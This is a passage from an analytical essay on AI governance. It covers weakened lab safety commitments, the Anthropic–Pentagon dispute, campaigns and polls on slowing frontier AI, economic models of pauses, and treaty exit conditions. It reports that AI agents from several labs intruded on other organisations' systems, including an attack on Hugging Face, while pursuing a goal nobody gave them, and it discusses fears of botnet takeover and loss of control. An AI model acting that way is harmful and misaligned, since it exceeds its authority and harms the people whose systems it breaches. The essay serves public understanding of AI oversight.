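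Google removed all of this on 4 February 2025. In the new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and mentions human rights only as something these measures should align with. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls that mention "almost meaningless". Love, Solon and Alba (2025) report in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that Google, when asked for its reasons, pointed to a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points out that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration.

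Google's ban lasted nearly seven years, which is long for this industry. The staff protest shows that professional culture can make a very large company give up a contract. But Amazon and Microsoft never made the same promise, so Google was leaving military business to its rivals. Google could also end the ban by editing a web page. The ban did not stop Project Maven, because other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work.

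### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

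Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied, so outsiders did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026. At least eight of the 20 signatories therefore seem to have published nothing comparable a year after the deadline. xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety information about the model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and nothing further happened.

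More than half of the companies published a framework, probably because publishing one is easy and anyone can see whether a company has done it. No company has publicly cancelled a model because of the promise not to build. The Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do, but by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both signed it, had made parts of their own frameworks depend on their rivals' actions.

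### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a promise like this eight months before Seoul. The 2023 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

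The original promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the 2024 version widened this exception to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic decided that security at that level did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that few employees could do so, and that the biological risks it was guarding against would come mainly from large numbers of outside users.

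In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turns the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic warns that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

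The main reason Anthropic gave was that if it paused while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reports. Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would also trigger expensive measures, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

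Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as conditional on other companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

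Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and then warmed to it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company won't follow. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra openness. Their argument is reasonable, but it means accepting that the industry's best-known promise to pause was never likely to be kept.

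The policy has changed four more times since then. Some of the changes tightened it. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to approve outside reviewers. In July it narrowed access to completely unredacted risk reports. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to see them, and the new rule requires only that at least 200 employees can. Anthropic also said that AI would not count as having automated AI research if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for each change, but the shuttle engineers also gave plausible reasons at each step.

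### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". It replaced this rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI may now release a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The old rule also judged a model's risk after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds.

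A bigger change was a clause about rivals in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). If another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may now "adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI makes these judgements itself. It also moved persuasion, such as political manipulation, out of the framework and into its rules for using its products. The company presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

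OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI made a real sacrifice, and did so after the attack had already embarrassed it.

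OpenAI's safety framework also affected how it handled a coming model, Astra. OpenAI had found that Astra might reach "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards during development as well as at release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, the first the company had given at that level. If OpenAI had wanted to get around its own rules, it could have called the evidence ambiguous. By then it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) notes that the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

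### The limits Anthropic refused to drop

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address.

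On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. According to the undisputed account in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk (a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage) or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

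Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, and again on 27 August after seeing the government's evidence. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and worried about "overly constrained AI models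 shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it has kept both limits. It did give up its pause promise, publishing the policy without it on the same day Hegseth gave his ultimatum. The ultimatum didn't cause that change, since Karnofsky had been pushing for it for about a year.

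One likely reason is that the military limits never required Anthropic to fall behind its competitors. It could keep training better models and selling them to everyone else, while a pause would have threatened the whole business. The limits were also clear, because Anthropic could abandon them only by signing a contract, whereas it could have argued indefinitely about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also had some bargaining power, because the government kept discussing work with its new Mythos model.

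It's less clear how much the limits achieve. They exist only in a contract, and Anthropic can neither enforce them technically nor see how the military uses Claude. If Hegseth was right about the other vendors, the Pentagon can buy what it wants elsewhere. But the norm has supporters outside the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

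### Which promises survived

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What rivals did | What outsiders could check | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding GPT-2 | Low | Five groups replicated it | Whether OpenAI had released it | Ended after nine months |
| NeurIPS impact statements | Some writing time | Not applicable | The text | Checklist after one year |
| Google's weapons ban | Military contracts | Amazon and Microsoft never joined | Some contracts | Removed after nearly seven years |
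| Publishing a safety framework | Low | Twelve companies did it | The text | Still standing, now partly law |
| Anthropic's pause | Possibly its position in the market | Most made weaker promises | Very little | Dropped after 29 months |
| OpenAI's "medium risk" limit | Delayed releases | Several had looser rules | Very little | Loosened after 16 months |
| Anthropic's military limits | Billions of dollars, by its account | Other vendors accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Hegseth | The contract, but not the use | Kept |

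Seven promises are too few to separate these causes, but the sacrifice a promise required clearly doesn't explain the pattern alone. NeurIPS gave up a norm within a year even though it took very little effort to follow, while Anthropic kept the promise that required the largest sacrifice. Rivals' conduct fits the pattern better. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all cited competition, between countries or companies, when they weakened a promise. The promise Anthropic kept was a limit it could observe without losing the race to build better models. The promises that matter most for misaligned AI are promises to stop building, and these are the hardest for a company to keep when its rivals don't do the same.

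Outside checking has been too weak for anyone to judge how well it works. For most of this period, each company decided for itself whether its models had crossed a threshold, and independent evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI only in autumn 2026. Until then, outsiders could check little more than whether companies had published their documents, which they mostly had.

Laws have strengthened that habit. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any significant change, and New York and the European Union have related rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic has one too. A company can therefore no longer quietly abandon its framework, but it still largely decides how strict the framework is and can weaken it as long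 as it says so.

The Pentagon dispute shows that governments can also use the law against a norm. If the Washington ruling stands, other AI companies will know that they can lose far more than the contract if they refuse a military use.

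## The campaigns to ban or slow frontier AI

When AI companies weakened their promises, they usually pointed to rivals that had promised less. Campaigners have therefore tried to get everyone to stop or slow down at the same time. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, but no leading company paused. A second wave of campaigns began in late 2025, and by the summer of 2026 many of the people calling for restraint were themselves building frontier AI.

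The campaigners' main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system creates a better AI system, which then creates an even better one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that this has become plausible because AI systems can now program, do mathematics and work coherently for long periods. He adds that researchers lack a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out.

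### A ban and a conditional pledge

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the 2023 letter, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outsmart humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 prominent signatories on the first day, including Prince Harry and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories from both parties, including Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, once national security adviser to President Obama. More than 50,000 people had signed by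 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Signing was easy for most of these people, because they don't build AI. In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a much harder commitment for researchers at seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Each would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for an agreed number of months if enough of their colleagues promised the same. They could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

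*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that organisers first survey researchers to find out what kind of pledge they would accept. If enough of them liked some version, researchers would sign it on a secure website, using their real names and proving where they worked. The site would publish only a count for each company, without naming the company, and would reveal the names only if the pledge took effect. Researchers would not have to walk out alone, just as parents who joined the Chinese associations against foot-binding did not have to be the only ones with unbound daughters.

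The author admits that there are serious obstacles. Researchers could lose their jobs, and a foreign one on a common type of American work visa would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Chinese researchers might face worse. There is also no completely safe way to verify a work email address. One commenter estimated that less trustworthy companies were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need xAI's staff as well. The author agreed that researchers might be losing their power to slow things down. (If AI systems take over most of the research, a strike by humans won't stop it.)

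The author took the idea for the pledge from the scientists who gave up on mirror life, though those scientists had much less to lose. The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports. The company warned in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

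Over the next few months, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. The attack on Hugging Face was the best known. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

In late July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A copy of the list saved on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026), and the total later reached at least 1,171. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They asked the American government to support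 international work on tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier".

The joint statement did not ask for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired this wording because people could sign if they merely wanted the world to be ready to act. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape it. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many employees wanted to slow down that summer.

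The statement may have done some good anyway. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The Saudi husbands changed their behaviour through the same mechanism, after learning what other men thought. Others went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

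### A resignation, an essay and a refusal

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. That Sunday OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A Chinese report, 杨's *AI面临失控？*, adds that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until companies shared safety standards. It also reports that investors had put $650 million into one start-up working on self-improving AI and $50 million into another, Inherent. The chief scientist of a company called Inherent had commented in support of the July statement.

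Two days after Pachocki's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this, though he said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano then warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

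Hubinger stayed in his job, and so did nearly everyone else who signed the July statement. A person can believe AI might kill everyone and still think quitting would only hand the work to someone more reckless. But if most concerned people reason this way, their concern has little effect on how fast the companies move.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked as a devoted group towards a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

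Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, mainly China. Amodei insisted that pacing doesn't mean stopping training or technical progress.

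President Trump rejected the idea within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, adding that "negative forces" were raising the subject. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said, "you can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thought a slowdown was unlikely, because of competing incentives within the industry.

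Trump did hold talks with China that month. During a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents, a step Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help after an accident, but it would not commit either country to slowing down.

### What Americans told pollsters

Hendrix collected five national American polls from 2026. In each, a majority said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The majorities ranged from 55% to 77%.

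| Pollster and date | What it asked, in short | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Should US AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should they stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | Not published | Not published |
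| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart, yet their totals differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for stopping and suggested that the stop would be temporary, while CBS's question did neither. The pollsters also used different samples, but the wording probably explains most of the gap. This helps campaigners in one way, because it suggests that a temporary halt with a stated purpose is much more popular than an open-ended one.

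Americans mostly want AI companies to slow down rather than stop, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concludes. In a June poll in AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll thought the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority. But supporters of pacing, supporters of a ban and many opponents of both could all agree with that goal.

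A ban can also poll well. In early September, two progressive lawmakers were backing a bill to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a regulator existed. Common Dreams reports that 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported it. People who prefer safeguards when given three options may still approve of a ban when asked only about a ban.

The public was probably wary of AI before the incidents of 2026. In January, before any of them, Fox found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults. As quoted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. An advocacy group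 paid for that survey, but its results fit the later ones. The people whose views changed most in 2026 were probably those inside the companies.

AI researchers seem wary too. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But that figure combines two importantly different positions, and in the CBS poll more than three times as many Americans wanted to slow development as wanted to stop it.

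Few people have acted on these opinions. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal from the protest group PauseAI, describes a campaign across 12 national groups. It says that the largest AI safety protest up to then, in London, had 300 participants.

### What the companies actually changed

Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures belong to a care norm and may make development safer, but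 they don't limit its speed.

Anthropic had already committed to Amodei's first step, embedded evaluators. In October it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

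Embedded evaluators could make a slowdown much easier to verify, because someone with an employee's access can see which models a company is training and what it uses them for. That would help if AI companies agreed on a speed limit, which they have not yet done.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before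 using it to improve the next one.

The AI Futures Project is more skeptical, and estimates in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research, so its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even if the true delay were several times longer, it would be only a couple of weeks.

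The waiting period matters more, because it slows the loop in which each model helps build its successor. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. All these estimates are the middles of very wide ranges.

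Opinion changed much faster than conduct. At the start of June, no frontier company had publicly called for a coordinated way to pause. By mid-September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both spoken of a need to slow down. By December, the clearest measured slowdown was a few days, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 two months after Amodei's first essay.

The executives may still be sincere. The July statement predicted that companies wouldn't slow down alone, and competition law may prevent them from agreeing to slow down together. But some companies have also resisted regulation. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills on compulsory outside audits in several states. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) responded to the same gap, and appeared on 18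 November, around the time Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

### What the extra time is for

People who agree that AI is moving too fast disagree about what should happen during a slowdown, mostly because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

Amodei thinks another year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from the simple models of the time. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how these faults arise and try to remove them. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

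The AI Futures Project doesn't think a year or two would be enough. Its July proposal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a long slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without falling behind.

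Others want a ban. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. On that view, slowing development without stopping it would achieve very little. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and his co-authors proposed forbidding superintelligence for about 20 years while governments build institutions that could control it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has argued that people should never develop some levels of AI.

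The length of the delay also determines who has to take part. Finke puts America's lead over China at about seven months. If alignment needs only a few more months of work, American companies could delay without China and stay ahead. Amodei's delay of a year or two is longer than the lead, unless chip export controls widen it, and a delay until 2040 is impossible without China.

### The case against slowing down

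Opponents of a slowdown worry first about delaying AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay will mean deaths that AI could have prevented.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Even if advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. By this rough calculation, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a year of research could remove a tenth of it should accept the delay, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should not. The calculation assumes that the extra year reduces the risk, and it leaves out future generations. Counting them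 would favour caution.

A second fear is that a temporary ban would become permanent. Congress, for example, has kept renewing its restriction on trials with edited embryos. To enforce an AI ban, governments would need to monitor the world's large computer clusters, and the people who ran the monitoring would have reasons to keep it. Finke accepts that someone might spend money to prolong an agreement after AI had become safe, or even deliberately cause AI incidents to keep the agreement from ending.

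The most politically influential fear is that China would take the lead. This is a good argument against an American pause of several years that China ignored, but a weaker one against an agreement with China. Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is a prediction about a deal that nobody has yet tried to negotiate. Losing the lead would be terrible if the main danger is a hostile government with better weapons, but an AI system that nobody can control could be equally deadly whether it is Chinese or American.

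The financial stakes make all these arguments harder to settle. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on investors' narrative about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth is in those shares. A government that slowed AI could cause a market crash well before anyone benefited.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

Some economists' models from autumn 2026 quantify these choices. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower during an AI "takeoff", a period of rapid AI improvement. It gives the chance of a global catastrophe for takeoffs that would last 18 or 36 months at full speed.

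| What happens | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone and works on safety | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

In this model, even a pause by the leader alone is much better than a race, contrary to the usual claim that stopping alone is pointless. But the leader in the model has about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one company pausing alone would achieve far less than the table suggests. The figures fit a country better, though a seven-month lead would also shorten its pause.

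A joint pause becomes more fragile the longer it lasts. At the start, a follower that secretly continued development would need 12 months to catch the leader. If it began cheating after 24 months of compliance, it would need less than six months, presumably because it would have much more computing power by then. Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating about twice as fast.

The results also depend heavily on how much danger the modeller assumes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe under racing, which a common rule reduces to 5.8%, a drop of 69 percentage points. With a starting chance of 25%, the rule reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 points. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5% to 10%, although the survey questions weren't specifically about a race at full speed.

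Slowing down doesn't make anybody safer by itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats catastrophe as a hazard, a chance per month that it happens now if it hasn't happened yet. If these monthly hazards add up to H, then

> P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−H)

With a hazard of 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard H is 0.12 after a year, and the chance of catastrophe is about 11%. Suppose this danger comes from having a certain kind of model in the world, and a slowdown extends that stage from one year to two. H doubles to 0.24, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 21%. Safety research during the slowdown would have to halve the monthly hazard to keep the chance at 11%.

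Some danger may come from the speed of change. If so, slowing down would help even without new research, because people would have longer to notice problems and react. A halt before dangerous models exist would also avoid exposing people to them. But the kind of slowdown Amodei wants would take place while increasingly capable models are already in use, so its value depends mostly on how much alignment research gets done during it.

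### When a ban would end

Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none of them defined what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mostly explained how a country could leave. An AI agreement needs to define those conditions, because most people who want one also want the benefits of AI eventually.

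Finke assumes a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model and grades several conditions for raising the cap. "Accuracy" in the table is Finke's grade for how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Does it need technical alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | No, but the danger may be unchanged |
| A country cites extraordinary events and leaves | Low | No |
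| AI causes no serious incidents for some time | Medium | Only for the systems already allowed |
| Governments create one global AI project | Medium | Not to create it, but to decide what it can safely build |
| Research and society are better prepared | High | Yes, for the danger of AI that escapes control |
| There is no condition | Medium | No, unless the members later agree to end the treaty because AI has become safe |

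Progress in preparedness, which includes alignment research, is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy. Governments might ask a council of experts whether alignment methods work, demand a mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, or ask researchers to list all the concepts a model uses and show that these explain its answers. All three require technical work that nobody has finished.

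They would also have to guard against a test that is too easy to pass. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had lifted its ban after the first result would have made a mistake. The treaty would therefore depend on the half of technical alignment that deals with checking AI systems.

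The prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025 also depends on alignment research, because it would be lifted only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence will be safe and controllable. Campaigners can build public support without that research, but scientists can't honestly agree until someone knows how to make superintelligence safe and controllable. The ban would give researchers time to work on this and would stay in force if they failed.

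Finke recommends a compromise. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If governments still couldn't agree, they could extend it by two years or let it end. Any country could leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. That would reassure governments afraid of being overtaken, but it is shorter than the six months' notice in the landmine treaty, which five countries used to leave as soon as they felt threatened. The ban could also expire before alignment is solved.

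Amodei's comparison with bacteria raises a further problem for any ban that is meant to be lifted eventually. If researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of 2023, they may also be unable to learn how to control a superintelligence from the models a ban would allow. Supporters of a ban can reply that the models of 2026 would already take years to study, and that discoveries about how they work might apply to stronger ones. Nobody knows how well such discoveries would apply. If they apply poorly, governments would eventually have to choose between keeping the ban permanently and allowing stronger models without being sure they were safe.

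Only a permanent ban would avoid the need for alignment research, and it would have to keep getting stricter. Finke points out that a cap on computing power doesn't stop progress, because developers would still find better training data and algorithms. A cluster too small to train a dangerous model today might be large enough in ten years, so inspectors would have to monitor increasingly small computers owned by a growing number of people.

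## Whether institutions can govern AI systems that are not aligned

Instead of permanently banning dangerous AI, people could live with AI systems that nobody has fully aligned, as they already live with one another. Employers can't read their employees' minds and neighbours disagree about religion, but laws, jobs and reputations limit what most people do. Institutional checks might limit AI systems in the same way.

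### The argument from human societies

The argument has four steps:

1. People hold different values, and nobody can be certain what another person wants.
2. Societies are stable anyway, because norms, roles, courts and penalties keep behaviour within limits.
3. The same arrangements can keep AI systems within limits, either directly or through the people who run them.
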